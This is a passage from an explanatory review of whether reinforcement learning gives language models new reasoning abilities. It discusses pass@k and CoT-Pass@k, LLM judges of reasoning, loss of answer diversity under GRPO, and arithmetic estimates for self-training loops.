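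Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If d of n attempts meet this condition, the estimate is 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k). A language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into solutions and found that the judges did not reliably detect them. Two of the judges responded mainly to whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the solution used it consistently.

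#### What the measure leaves out

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time with one method has the same pass@k as a model that solves it 2% of the time with each of five methods. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school word problems, one with GRPO and the other by fine-tuning on the model's shortest correct solutions. The model's answers became less varied with GRPO and more varied with fine-tuning, but the two versions had almost the same pass@8 and pass@32.

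Their second finding is that an apparent gain in ability can depend on which model is used for comparison. On 100 harder problems, the GRPO version beat the fine-tuned one on a single attempt, but neither did significantly better than the model before training. The fine-tuned version scored about three points lower than that original model, and the GRPO version scored roughly the same as it.

### Where the two camps disagree

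Part of the dispute is over what "new" means. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle the base model could already produce almost any solution. Saying that it already had a capability is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. If the base model would need a billion attempts to solve a problem, the ability to solve it after training is new for any practical purpose, even if each step in the solution is familiar.

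The camps largely agree on the mechanism. Sun and colleagues accept that a model learns nothing from pass/fail rewards if no attempt succeeds, and they got past this by rewarding partial success. Yue and colleagues studied problems that the base model could often solve within a few hundred attempts, and they name better exploration as a way forward. The nearly perfect results on unfamiliar puzzles are therefore compatible with the loss of coverage on familiar mathematics. Strozzi's two rounds of fine-tuning are also weak evidence about the effects of thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

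The main disagreement is whether longer training with ordinary pass/fail checks can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. ProRL's results suggest that it can. But coverage was still falling after 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' longest GRPO run, and they left open whether more training would reverse this. A direct test would apply ProRL's training to problems with no leaked answers and give the base model thousands of attempts at each one.

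### Applying the test to arithmetic

Sums of long numbers avoid most of these confounds. Developers can generate problems that don't appear in any training text, and a model has almost no chance of guessing a 29-digit answer.

The experiments with SECToR and with Lee and colleagues' addition loop measured accuracy on single answers and didn't directly compare pass@k. A rough calculation suggests that both loops would pass this test easily. If a model got each digit of a 100-digit answer right 90% of the time, independently, it would need about 38,000 attempts on average to get one fully correct answer. At 50% per digit, it would need about 10³⁰. Models also tend to drop digits on sums far longer than those they trained on, which makes a correct answer even less likely.

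SECToR probably also passes a stricter version of the test, in which the starting model may use written steps, because the range of problems it could solve with those steps kept growing during self-training. However, the loops only extended the length of problems the two models could solve, since both had already learned the operation itself from correct examples.

For the model that multiplies by repeated addition, the result depends on the problem and the method. If it gets each addition right 99% of the time, its pass@4 on 47 × 36 is 99%, so this product isn't new to it.

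Repeated addition almost never gets 4,738 × 3,625 right, so solving that problem is a new capability compared with this method. But a base model that works digit by digit usually gets the answer right, so the capability is not new if that method is allowed. A fair test therefore has to give the base model the best slow method it can carry out, as well as more attempts.
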